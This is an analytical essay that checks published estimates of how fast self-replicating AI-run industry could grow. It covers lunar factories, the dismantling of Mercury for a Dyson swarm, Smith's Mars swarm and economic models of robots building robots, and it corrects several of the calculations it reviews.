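Today's machines contain many types of part because engineers on Earth can order almost anything from a supplier. AI could redesign the machines around a few standard parts and common elements, even if the results were heavier and less efficient. A lunar excavator doesn't need to be as good as one on Earth if the factory can easily make two. Borgue and Hein blame immature AI for some of their probe's limits. They kept the probe small enough for people on Earth to manage, which ruled out the heavy equipment needed to print electronics.

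The electronics could be simpler too. In *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*, an article on 3DPrint.com, Ellery proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which need little more than nickel, tungsten, glass and an alloy called Kovar. His team has used a small neural network to control a rover, and hopes to print such networks instead of standard computers. But vacuum tubes could not run anything like the AI that is supposed to manage the factory, so the robots would need either imported processors or a radio link to computers elsewhere.

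Importing only the processors may be the best option for a long time. Each humanoid robot in the plan of Metzger and colleagues has a mass of 150 kg, including 15 kg of electronics. At 99.99% closure, only 15 g of each robot could be imported. A square centimetre of silicon chip weighs less than a fifth of a gram, so 15 g is enough for dozens of bare chips. The factory would then have to make the circuit boards, wiring, cameras and motors itself, which is still hard but doesn't require the most advanced kind of foundry.

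This weakens the argument that chips alone would hold back growth, at least up to a billion tonnes. Light imports don't solve the shortage of bearings, seals and lost reagents, because a large industry would need those in much greater quantities, nor do they help if each missing part requires a long chain of other machines. AI could search for designs with shorter chains, but nobody knows how short they can get, and some of the necessary manufacturing knowledge may exist only in the habits of experienced workers.

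Vacuum and dust could also increase the need for imports. Ellery's feasibility paper excludes dust as a general problem of working on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues tested equipment outdoors, on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea, but the complete production systems that NASA had tested by then made only oxygen. A seal that lasts for years on a volcano might fail within weeks in lunar dust, and a factory that had to import replacements that often would have much lower closure than you would calculate from its parts list.

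A long test in a large vacuum chamber on Earth could show how serious these problems are. Engineers would give an AI-run factory simulated lunar soil and power, and weigh everything else that went in. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a suitable measure, the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything needed for replication. The factory would have to copy itself several times, because the first copy might work only thanks to the original machines' excellent bearings and full tanks of reagents, whereas the third would depend on tools the factory had made itself.

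Engineers could also record how many new types of part the factory needed each time it stopped importing one. If that number averaged well below one, and redesign brought the Tukey ratio down from about 5% to 0.01% within a couple of years, closure would no longer be a strong reason to doubt rapid growth. If the ratio stayed near 1%, or each copy was less precise than the last, a large space industry would still be limited by Earth's launch capacity. A chamber on Earth can't reproduce lunar gravity, so a small plant on the Moon would still have to repeat the test.

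## Calculations for taking apart Mercury and building a Dyson swarm

A complete Dyson swarm is the largest project in the Solar System for which anyone has published a construction schedule. The best-known schedule takes the material from Mercury, which is rich in metal, has weak gravity and almost no atmosphere, and gets nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth. The schedule lasts 31 years, though some people have since argued that the work could take only months, and others that it should take millennia. All sides assume nearly complete manufacturing closure, which lunar engineers are still trying to design.

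### Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that sending probes to every galaxy within reach would take about six hours of the Sun's output. The paper also describes how to build a Dyson swarm to collect that energy. The journal version cuts this plan to a paragraph, but the preprint gives it in full.

The collectors would orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere has an area of 4.21 × 10²² m². If half of Mercury's mass becomes collectors, each square metre can have a mass of 3.92 kg, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors beam solar energy to Mercury, where it powers machines that dig up rock and electromagnetic launchers that throw it into space. Factories then turn the rock into more collectors, which send back more energy.

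| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Seed | 1 km² of solar panels on Mercury |
| Share of the collected sunlight that becomes usable power on Mercury | 1/3 |
| Share of that power that lifts material off the planet | 1/10 |
| Energy needed to lift 1 kg off Mercury | about 9 million joules |
| Share of the material suitable for collectors | 1/2 |
| Time to make material into collectors and put them in orbit | 5 years |

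Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the details fairly unimportant, because exponential growth will complete the disassembly in a few cycles as long as the loop works at all.

The seed's square kilometre of panels would supply about 3 GW at Mercury's distance from the Sun, of which 0.3 GW would lift 33 kg of rock a second, or nearly 3,000 tonnes a day. That is thousands of times as much as the first lunar equipment proposed by Metzger and colleagues would process. The panels alone would have a mass of roughly 4,000 tonnes, and the matching mines and launchers would add much more. A seed a tenth the size would add only two or three years to the schedule, but someone would still have to design it and land it on Mercury.

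The 31 years therefore start once a fully automated mine is working on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any task people can do can be automated, and they say only that AI and self-replicating machines could plausibly arrive within the next few millennia. They do not estimate the delay between AGI and the seed.

### Why the five years is not a doubling time

The five years in this calculation cannot be its doubling time, although several people who have used it online describe it that way. Starting from 1 km² of panels, six doublings in 30 years would produce only 64 km². The full swarm has an area of 4.21 × 10¹⁶ km², which would take about 55 doublings.

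The five years is a lag between launching material and getting working collectors from it. If A is the area of working collectors, and each square kilometre can launch the material for r square kilometres of new ones in a year, then

growth of A per year = r × (A five years earlier)

The assumptions in the table make r about 135. It rises to about 220 if the lifting energy is averaged over the whole planet, because gravity weakens as Mercury shrinks. With these two values, the equation gives 36 and 33 years to empty Mercury, close to the published 31. The collector area grows in five-year steps at first, as in the preprint's graph, and eventually doubles about every eight months.

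A collector in this model takes only two or three days to gather the energy needed to launch and build another one. Without any lag, Mercury would be gone in two to four months. Nearly all of the 31 years therefore comes from the assumed lag, which Armstrong and Sandberg justify only by noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit.

The 31 years end when the last rock leaves Mercury. Because of the lag, everything launched in the previous five years is still being made into collectors or moved into place at that point. Growth is so fast that this material makes up more than 99% of the swarm. The complete swarm would start work about 36 years after the seed.

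### What happens with a shorter lag

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested scaling the result in proportion to the doubling time. If a five-year doubling time gives 30 years, a six-month doubling time might give three years and a one-month doubling time might give six months. He thinks monthly doubling is plausible for very advanced technology, partly because grass can grow about that fast.

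His method keeps the number of periods at six, which is too few if each period is a doubling. Keeping it at six is also wrong if each period is a lag, because the number of cycles rises as the cycles get shorter. The table compares his results with both corrected versions, all starting from the same 1 km² seed.

| Length of the period | Kokotajlo's scaling | If the period is a doubling time | If the period is a lag |
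|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30 years | about 280 years | 33–36 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | about 28 years | 5–6 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | about 4½ years | about 1½ years |

Someone who later questioned a different Dyson swarm estimate counted the doublings correctly and got about four years for monthly doubling. Kokotajlo's broader point still holds, since a much faster industry could take Mercury apart in a few years. But his own numbers are too low by a factor of about two to nine, depending on which meaning of the period he uses.

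A one-month lag is hard to achieve because collectors launched from Mercury would normally need at least a good part of an 88-day orbit to spread around the Sun. A lag of 88 days gives a total of three to three and a half years.

The builders also can't save time by scattering collectors at random. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that in a dense swarm with fully random orbits, collisions would destroy the collectors in about one orbital period. Armstrong and Sandberg expect orderly orbits and small course corrections to prevent this, but the factories would then have to make many billions of collectors that can steer.

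The larger omission is machinery. The model includes only collectors, but the mines, launchers and factories would also have to double every eight months. In the final year they would handle about 2 × 10²³ kg. If each machine processed its own mass every day, the machines would need a total mass of about 6 × 10²⁰ kg, more than half the mass of Ceres. At Shubov's slower rate for metalworking machines, the total would be around 10²² kg, or about 3% of Mercury's mass.

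Mercury has enough material for all this equipment. But a factory's doubling time depends on how fast machines can make machines, which the calculation leaves out. An eight-month doubling time is close to the fastest in the lunar study by Metzger and colleagues, and about half the 17 months in the faster of NASA's two growth curves. At that NASA rate, 55 doublings would take almost 80 years.

### Getting power to Mercury and heat away from it

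Another online critic argued that the plan breaks the laws of physics, because mirrors cannot make sunlight brighter than the surface of the Sun. This does limit the power mirrors could deliver, but the critic put the maximum at about 10¹⁵ W, using a badly wrong ratio between the sizes of the Sun and Mercury. The correct maximum is about 5 × 10²¹ W, which is what Mercury would receive if the Sun's surface surrounded it on all sides. At its peak, the loop needs between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ W, 100 to 200 times more than that maximum.

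Sandberg replied that the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity, and then perhaps into microwaves for receivers on Mercury, rather than shine it at the planet. The critic answered that concentrating so much power by any method would violate the second law of thermodynamics. It would not, because the collectors would turn only some of the sunlight into useful power and lose the rest as heat to cold space. Lasers on Earth already heat small targets far above the temperature of the Sun's surface.

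Waste heat is a much stronger objection. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay responding to the paper, calculates that Mercury's surface would reach about 97,000 K if it absorbed the Sun's entire output. That overstates the problem, since more than 99% of the swarm is not yet working when the last rock leaves. But even the loop's actual peak power would heat the surface to around 20,000 K if all of it became heat there. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material the essay cites melts at about 4,000 K.

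Mercury would have to radiate this heat away, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its surface temperature:

radiated power = σ × surface area × temperature⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per m² per K⁴. Overcoming Mercury's gravity to take it apart requires at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ J. The minimum time depends on how hot the surface is allowed to get and how much of the power reaching Mercury goes into lifting rock instead of heating the planet.

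| Surface temperature | 10% of power lifts rock | 50% lifts rock | 95% lifts rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 120,000 years | 13,500 years | 710 years |
| 2,000 K | 7,600 years | 840 years | 44 years |
| 3,000 K | 1,500 years | 170 years | 9 years |
| 4,000 K | 470 years | 53 years | 3 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg use 10%, while *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* uses 50%. The 95% column would require excellent launchers and moving almost all refining off the planet. All the times would be about two-thirds longer if the planet's shrinking surface were the only radiator. Motors and ordinary electronics fail well below 1,000 K, so even the top row assumes that engineers can protect the equipment.

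The essay also considers ways around the limit. Storing the heat inside Mercury would not help for long, because the loop's peak power could heat the whole planet by 2,000 K in about a week. Heat also travels through rock far too slowly to spread evenly in that time. Structures held up by orbiting rings could carry extra radiators. Explosives could throw off rock in bursts, which would require no permanent equipment on the surface that could melt and would let the planet cool between blasts. None of these ideas has a design detailed enough to estimate a construction time.

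Heat would not matter for the first two decades. At 1,000 K Mercury can radiate about 4 × 10¹⁸ W, and the loop reaches that level after roughly 22 years. By then the collectors would supply about 250,000 times the world's present energy use, though the swarm would be only about 0.000004% complete. Heat is therefore a very strong objection to finishing the swarm in 31 years from Mercury alone, but almost no objection to building an industry much larger than Earth's.

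### Using less material, or many small asteroids

Sandberg now prefers much lighter collectors, made from foil so thin that the pressure of sunlight would support it against the Sun's gravity. He thinks they would cut the material required by orders of magnitude, so the largest asteroids would supply enough and Mercury would not be needed. The preprint already suggests that the collectors would probably be films about 0.001 mm thick, supported by stiffer struts. Iron film that thin has a mass of about 8 g per square metre, 1/500 of the figure used in the calculation.

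A full swarm of such film would use about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts, or 0.2% if half the material were waste. In the lag model, needing so little material cuts the time to launch everything to about 15 years, even with the original five-year lag. It also cuts the minimum time set by heat from 13,500 years to about 45, at 1,000 K and if half the power goes to lifting rock.

Asteroids also have such weak gravity that lifting material takes little energy, and thousands of separate bodies have far more surface from which to radiate heat. But the asteroid belt's total mass is only about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, less than 1% of Mercury's. If half of that were usable, collectors covering a sphere at Mercury's distance could have a mass of no more than 28 g per square metre.

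Sunlight in the asteroid belt is also about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so collectors kept there would each produce about 2% as much power. Sending them inwards on a fuel-saving path would take about a year, which rules out a one-month lag. The fastest plan might start on Mercury, where energy is abundant, and move to the asteroids as the planet heats up. Sandberg regards waste heat as a real problem for concentrated mining, but is more worried about deciding how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage.

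Much longer estimates often assume a much larger structure. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) estimates that a sphere with the mass of Jupiter would take much longer than 1,000 years to build. Overcoming Jupiter's gravity would take as much energy as the Sun produces in 800 years, compared with about 80 minutes for Mercury. Because the projects differ, this estimate and the 31-year estimate could both be right.

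A small fraction of a swarm would be enough for most purposes. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which also expects construction to take decades, calculates that collecting 1% of the Sun's output would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass. That figure is consistent with using half-millimetre foil at Mercury's distance from the Sun. But the paper places its swarm at ten solar radii, where collectors of the same thickness would need only about 1/70 as much material, though they would get extremely hot.

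Whatever uses the swarm's power also turns it into heat, which has to be radiated away. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calculates that radiating the Sun's whole output at 255 K (−18 °C) takes a surface as large as a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. That surface would have nearly seven times the area of the collectors and, at 3.92 kg per square metre, more than three times the mass of Mercury. A swarm that ran its factories hotter could use smaller radiators, but finishing the collectors would not be enough to make all their power usable.

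### Stone's estimate of 20 to 60 years

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, expects construction of a Dyson swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI or transformative AI arrives. He thinks construction would take between 20 and 60 years. Together these ranges put completion between about 2055 and 2120. He considers asteroids a more plausible source of material than Mercury.

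When a reader asked why the range could not be shorter or longer, Stone agreed that he had not justified it. He had rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation and tried asteroid mining, orbits closer to the Sun, refining costs and different construction times. He has not published the model, because it is unfinished and he is unsure whether it would be safe to show that Dyson swarms are easier to build than people think. He asked readers to treat the range as his subjective opinion.

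Without Stone's model, nobody else can tell what keeps his lower limit above 20 years. He thinks five years is much too long to make a collector after AGI, and that days or weeks might be enough. In the original calculation, a lag that short would reduce the total to a year or two. Either something else in his model is slow, or his range includes a wide margin for problems he has not modelled. He suggests that a scarce material might be the limit, such as argon for ion thrusters or a material needed for onboard computers.

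He writes that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as the Earth. This figure is at least ten times too low. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times the world's energy use in 2019, and still about 7 billion times if the collectors are one-third efficient. His claim that a project reaching 0.1% is at least 80% of the way through holds for the original 1 km² seed, since 0.1% of the swarm takes about 45 of the 55 doublings.

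Stone's critics disagree about whether his estimate is too long or too short. One argued that monthly doubling would finish the job in about four years if heat were not a problem. Another thought even 31 years unrealistic, because most of the technology does not exist and the few groups working on parts of it are small, separate and short of money. The first objection is about growth after a self-building industry exists, while the second is mainly about the years before it does. Stone's starting window of 2035 to 2060 has to cover all of those earlier years, and he gives no calculation for them.

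### Smith's smaller swarm around Mars

In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) proposes a far smaller project. Factories on Mars would build about 5.5 billion mirrors of 290 kg each and launch them into low orbit. The mirrors would send sunlight to power stations on the ground, which would beam energy to Earth. The swarm would be complete once it delivered 18.5 TW, the world's energy use in 2019.

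Smith wrote the paper as an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, and a journal published it the next year as *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere* (2022). In both versions, Smith estimates that construction would take about fifty years and says that work could begin by 2040.

He chose Mars over Mercury because spacecraft can reach it more easily and its milder temperatures suit both people and electronics. Robots would arrive first, with human crews following about two years later. After four years of preparation, the swarm would start to supply the power for its own growth. The time to reach 5.5 billion mirrors depends on how much of that power stays on Mars:

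| Share of power kept for construction | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47 years |
| 70% | 60 years |
| 50% | 83 years |
| 30% or less | more than 100 years |

Going from one mirror to 5.5 billion takes about 32 doublings, so in the 47-year case the number of mirrors doubles about every 17 months. Mars gets much less sunlight than Mercury, and the mirrors take far more energy per kilogram to make than the Mercury collectors. Smith allows 10¹² J per mirror, or about 3.4 billion joules per kilogram, including the energy to expand the factories. Armstrong and Sandberg allow about 180 million joules per kilogram of collector, about 19 times less. In their model, the collectors reach 18.5 TW in about ten years, but this leaves out the energy needed to build factories.

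Launch capacity also limits how fast the swarm can grow. Smith finds that the swarm would not reach its target within 125 years if one electromagnetic launcher sent up a mirror every five seconds. The times in the table assume that one launcher is added each year. But 47 launchers could send up only about 300 million mirrors a year, and the last doubling requires 2.7 billion in 17 months. To meet the schedule, launchers would have to multiply along with the factories.

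The design also contains errors. The mirrors would orbit 55 km above Mars, where even its thin atmosphere would bring down such large, light objects almost at once. At the stated thickness of 5 cm, each mirror would have a mass of more than 80 tonnes, not the stated 90 kg, which would fit a film about 0.05 mm thick. On the other hand, Smith puts Mars at 1.88 times the Earth's distance from the Sun when the average is about 1.52, so the swarm would need about a third fewer mirrors than he calculates.

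The mirrors in Smith's swarm would intercept only about two trillionths of the Sun's output. The abstract describes the swarm's efficiency as 0.74–2.77% of the Sun's output, but those percentages are the share of the sunlight striking the mirrors that would arrive on Earth as electricity. Smith's paper and Armstrong and Sandberg's both give construction times of a few decades for what they call a Dyson swarm, but Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would collect hundreds of billions of times as much sunlight as Smith's.

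## Economic models of robots building robots on Earth

The schedules for Mercury and Mars depend on how fast machines can make more machines, a rate researchers mostly had to assume. Several researchers have used data on existing industry, which offer a firmer starting point, to estimate how quickly today's mines, factories and power stations could copy themselves if AI and robots did all the work. They usually estimate about once a year. These estimates describe an industry with Earth's ores, air and suppliers, so they are a better guide to industrial growth on Earth before a space industry starts than to growth on the Moon or an asteroid.

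### Forethought's three stages

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical growth to pass through three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots. Eventually it would use molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would advise them as they worked. The estimate allows a factor of two for bringing average workers closer to the level of the best, three for running every firm as well as the top firms, and two for office workers moving into manual jobs. A Forethought summary suggests that this could happen within a few years.

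Multiplying these factors assumes that the extra labour has enough equipment, materials and power. Heavy industry would need close to ten times the electricity to produce ten times the output. In Binder's model of the US economy, electricity takes about five years to reach eight times its starting level, even with robots working round the clock and no construction delays. Directing workers better could still help a lot early on, when few robots exist and people have to build the first robot factories.

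Once robots can replace workers, growth depends on how much machinery it takes to make more machinery. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. One compares factories' output with the value of their equipment. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both figures as billions), so the sector would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. They think AI control could make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to between six months and a year.

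The other way is to work out how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to buy a $100,000 robot in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the owner has to recover most of the factory's cost in that year. Building factories quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the wages of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

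The agreement between the two methods is weaker than it looks, because each gives a doubling time of about a year only after a large, rough correction. The note's main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix gives "a few years". Over the 47 doublings in the earlier Mercury example, three years per doubling instead of one would add almost a century.

Doublings would get shorter as the industry learned, because if robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would take one to five doublings, based on other industries. Costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and only a fifth of a doubling in computing under Moore's law. If such trends continued until there were as many robots as the Earth could power, the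 final doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumptions and less than a second on their aggressive ones. The sub-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, and they warn that factories or other equipment with slower learning curves could hold back the whole system.

### Growth rates from input-output tables

Comparing factories with their own output leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that supply them. Binder includes these suppliers with input-output tables, official statistics that record what each industry buys from every other industry. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder combines all these tables with the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

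A toy economy with two industries illustrates the method. Machine works make machinery, and power plants make electricity. Robots do all the labor and count as machinery.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| New machinery made each year per tonne of machinery in the works | 2 tonnes |
| Electricity needed to make a tonne of machinery | 15 MWh |
| Electricity generated each year per tonne of machinery in power plants | 20 MWh |
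| Share of all machinery that wears out each year | 10% |

Making one tonne of machinery a year takes 0.5 tonnes of machinery in the works and 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 tonnes in power plants, or 1.25 tonnes in total. Each tonne of machinery in the economy can therefore make 0.8 tonnes a year, of which 0.1 tonnes replace what wears out:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75) − 0.1 = 0.7 per year

At a continuous growth rate of 0.7 per year, the economy doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.99 years. To sustain this rate, 40% of its machinery must be in machine works and 60% in power plants. Counting only the machine works would give a growth rate of 1.9 per year and a doubling time of about four months, so leaving out suppliers can make growth look much faster than it is.

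Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), solves the same problem for 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. The equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the output that industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital required to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible g. It contains far more heavy industry than today's economy does: machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%.

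The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| What the calculation includes | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock shifts, with normal downtime | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
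| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. The cost of robots makes little difference, because robots account for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix. Consumption matters more. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people would save, while Binder's shorter article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

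Giving up fossil fuels also slows growth. With round-the-clock shifts and no construction delays, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar power and batteries. Binder's article puts it closer to two years than one. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this was far too little. Space industry would have to do without fossil fuels, since the Moon has no coal or oil and no air to burn them in. But solar panels in open space can get almost constant sunlight, so they would need far fewer batteries.

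#### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

The effect of construction delays depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose that machinery in the toy economy starts work only some time after the works have made it. Then

growth rate = 0.8 × e^(−growth rate × delay) − 0.1

A six-month delay raises the doubling time from 12 months to 16. If every machine were ten times as productive, the economy would double about once a month without the delay and every three and a half months with it. Faster machines alone cannot bring the doubling time down to weeks if a new factory takes half a year to build. The five-year lag slowed Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm in the same way.

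#### The slow start

These doubling times apply only after the economy has the right mix of industries. Suppose the toy economy begins with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, 900 of them in power plants that mostly supply homes. Its factories make 200 tonnes of machinery a year. Half of this replaces worn-out machinery, and the other half, which used to become household appliances, now goes into new factories and power plants. Homes still get the same amount of electricity. Machinery output doubles in about 17 months, but electricity output takes three and a half years to double.

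Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds the same pattern with 71 industries. Machinery and metals double within months because the US makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity grows more slowly because it starts from a much larger base and power plants need a lot of equipment. The table compares how many years electricity takes to reach each level, excluding construction delays.

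| Electricity output | Toy economy | Binder, today's working hours | Binder, round-the-clock shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the starting level | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 6.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With round-the-clock shifts, a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Scrapping houses and shops for parts would save a few months at most.

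#### Redesigning production

All these figures assume that robots replace people and nothing else changes. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how companies would redesign production once labour was nearly free. They could do without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since there is little use in a machine lasting 30 years if the economy will replace or outgrow it within five. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

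Part of the improvement comes from reviving older methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. Simple equipment that takes a lot of labour would also suit a lunar factory, which has to make or import everything it uses.

This history weakens the learning-curve argument. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, despite seventy years of experience and technical progress. Companies were learning to save labour by using more machinery. AI engineers would have good reason to save machinery instead, so growth could still speed up, but past falls in cost are a poor guide to how quickly.

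### Shulman's case for doublings within months

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks the doubling time would soon fall to months. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), he starts from the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars a year, enough by mass for about a billion human-sized robots. He compares switching car factories to robot production with the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, except that AIs would direct the workers through headsets.

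Shulman supposes that a $50,000 robot could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year, and so pay for itself within months. Like Davidson and Hadshar, he multiplies the cost of factories by about ten, because the factories must pay for themselves in one year instead of ten. He expects mass production, better design and the removal of human wages to cut costs by about the same factor. The resulting doubling time is less than a year at first, and months later on.

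The estimate depends on those two factors of ten cancelling out. If the savings were only threefold, the doubling time could be about three times as long. Shulman judges the saving to be tenfold but does not calculate it.

80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024) applies similar reasoning to energy. In sunny deserts, thin-film solar panels can produce as much energy as it took to make them in about two-thirds of a year. The price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement is realistic. He concludes that energy supply could eventually double every month. Binder's minimal solar design could double in weeks, which supports his conclusion for energy but not for the rest of the economy.

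Much of the gap between Shulman's estimate of months and Binder's estimate of a year therefore comes from different assumptions about technology. Binder's one-year figure is based on the production methods of 2017, while Shulman includes the improvements he expects from AI. When Binder allows for redesigned production, his estimate also falls to months.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complex organisms take longer to double, so an economy that makes computer chips might need years. Shulman replied that large animals grow slowly mainly because they have to find food, and that people spend years learning, whereas anyone can copy a trained AI at once. His reply is good on brains but weaker on supply chains, because the machines that print advanced chips contain thousands of parts, many from suppliers that make them for no other customer, and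 all of those suppliers would have to expand too.

### How fast robot production has grown so far

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that yearly production has been doubling about every three years on average across the types of robot they studied.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
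| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3½ years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2¾ years |

Denain and Rivière do not trust the growth trend for humanoid robots, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The slow growth of robotic arms is also a poor guide to growth after AGI, since today's arms can do only a narrow range of jobs and demand for them is limited.

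They looked at wartime production to see how a surge in demand might change this. US fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year when the country mobilised for the Second World War. A similar boost would let established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months. The extra output would take time to start, because a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

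The supply of gearboxes would limit humanoid production first. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement at a joint. The world's entire output of planetary and cycloidal reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Shulman's billion robots would need 2,000 times that supply, so the mass of cars a factory makes is a poor guide to how many robots it could build.

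This shortage looks temporary on Earth. Reducers need much less precision than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million plausible. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which would require production towards the top of that range. Supplying reducers would be harder on the Moon, where a factory would have to make them itself or import them along with its bearings and seals.

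None of this rules out yearly doubling later. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage and staff the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots. Their study is therefore stronger evidence about the delay before self-replication takes off than about the doubling time afterwards.

### Objections to the models

Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder argues that workers displaced by robots could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. This is reasonable on Earth, at least for tasks that most people can learn. But 20-fold growth takes only a little over four doublings, and the Mercury example takes 47. In space, any task that had to be done by hand would require astronauts, as in Shubov's factory, so automation there has to be nearly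 complete from the start.

In Binder's model, scarce metals slow growth on Earth only slightly. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the size of today's would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, which would take roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate in his model would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 per year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment.

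That result does not apply to the Moon. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal is scattered through ordinary minerals rather than forming separate grains of ore, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The copper concentration in lunar soil is about 70 times lower than that threshold. A lunar industry would have to import copper or design its machines to use very little.

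Computer chips could limit growth more than metals. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production might be too complex to double every year, however much investors spent on it. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so it could build extra chip plants early to make up for long construction times. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail, and that his model could miss a chip shortage because it counts chips as part of a larger industry. His estimates assume that running an AI worker takes about as much computing power as a human brain. He agrees that computing costs could slow growth considerably if it took 1,000 times as much, though he doubts this would last long.

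The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* challenges the economic theory. Davidson's earlier growth projections and those in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) draw on models in which output rises in direct proportion to capital, so extra machines never become less useful. Binder's method makes a similar assumption, that doubling every input doubles output. This is reasonable once machines can do all the work, because extra machines lose value today mainly for lack of people to run them, but not when the economy runs short of something machines can't make, such as land or rich ore.

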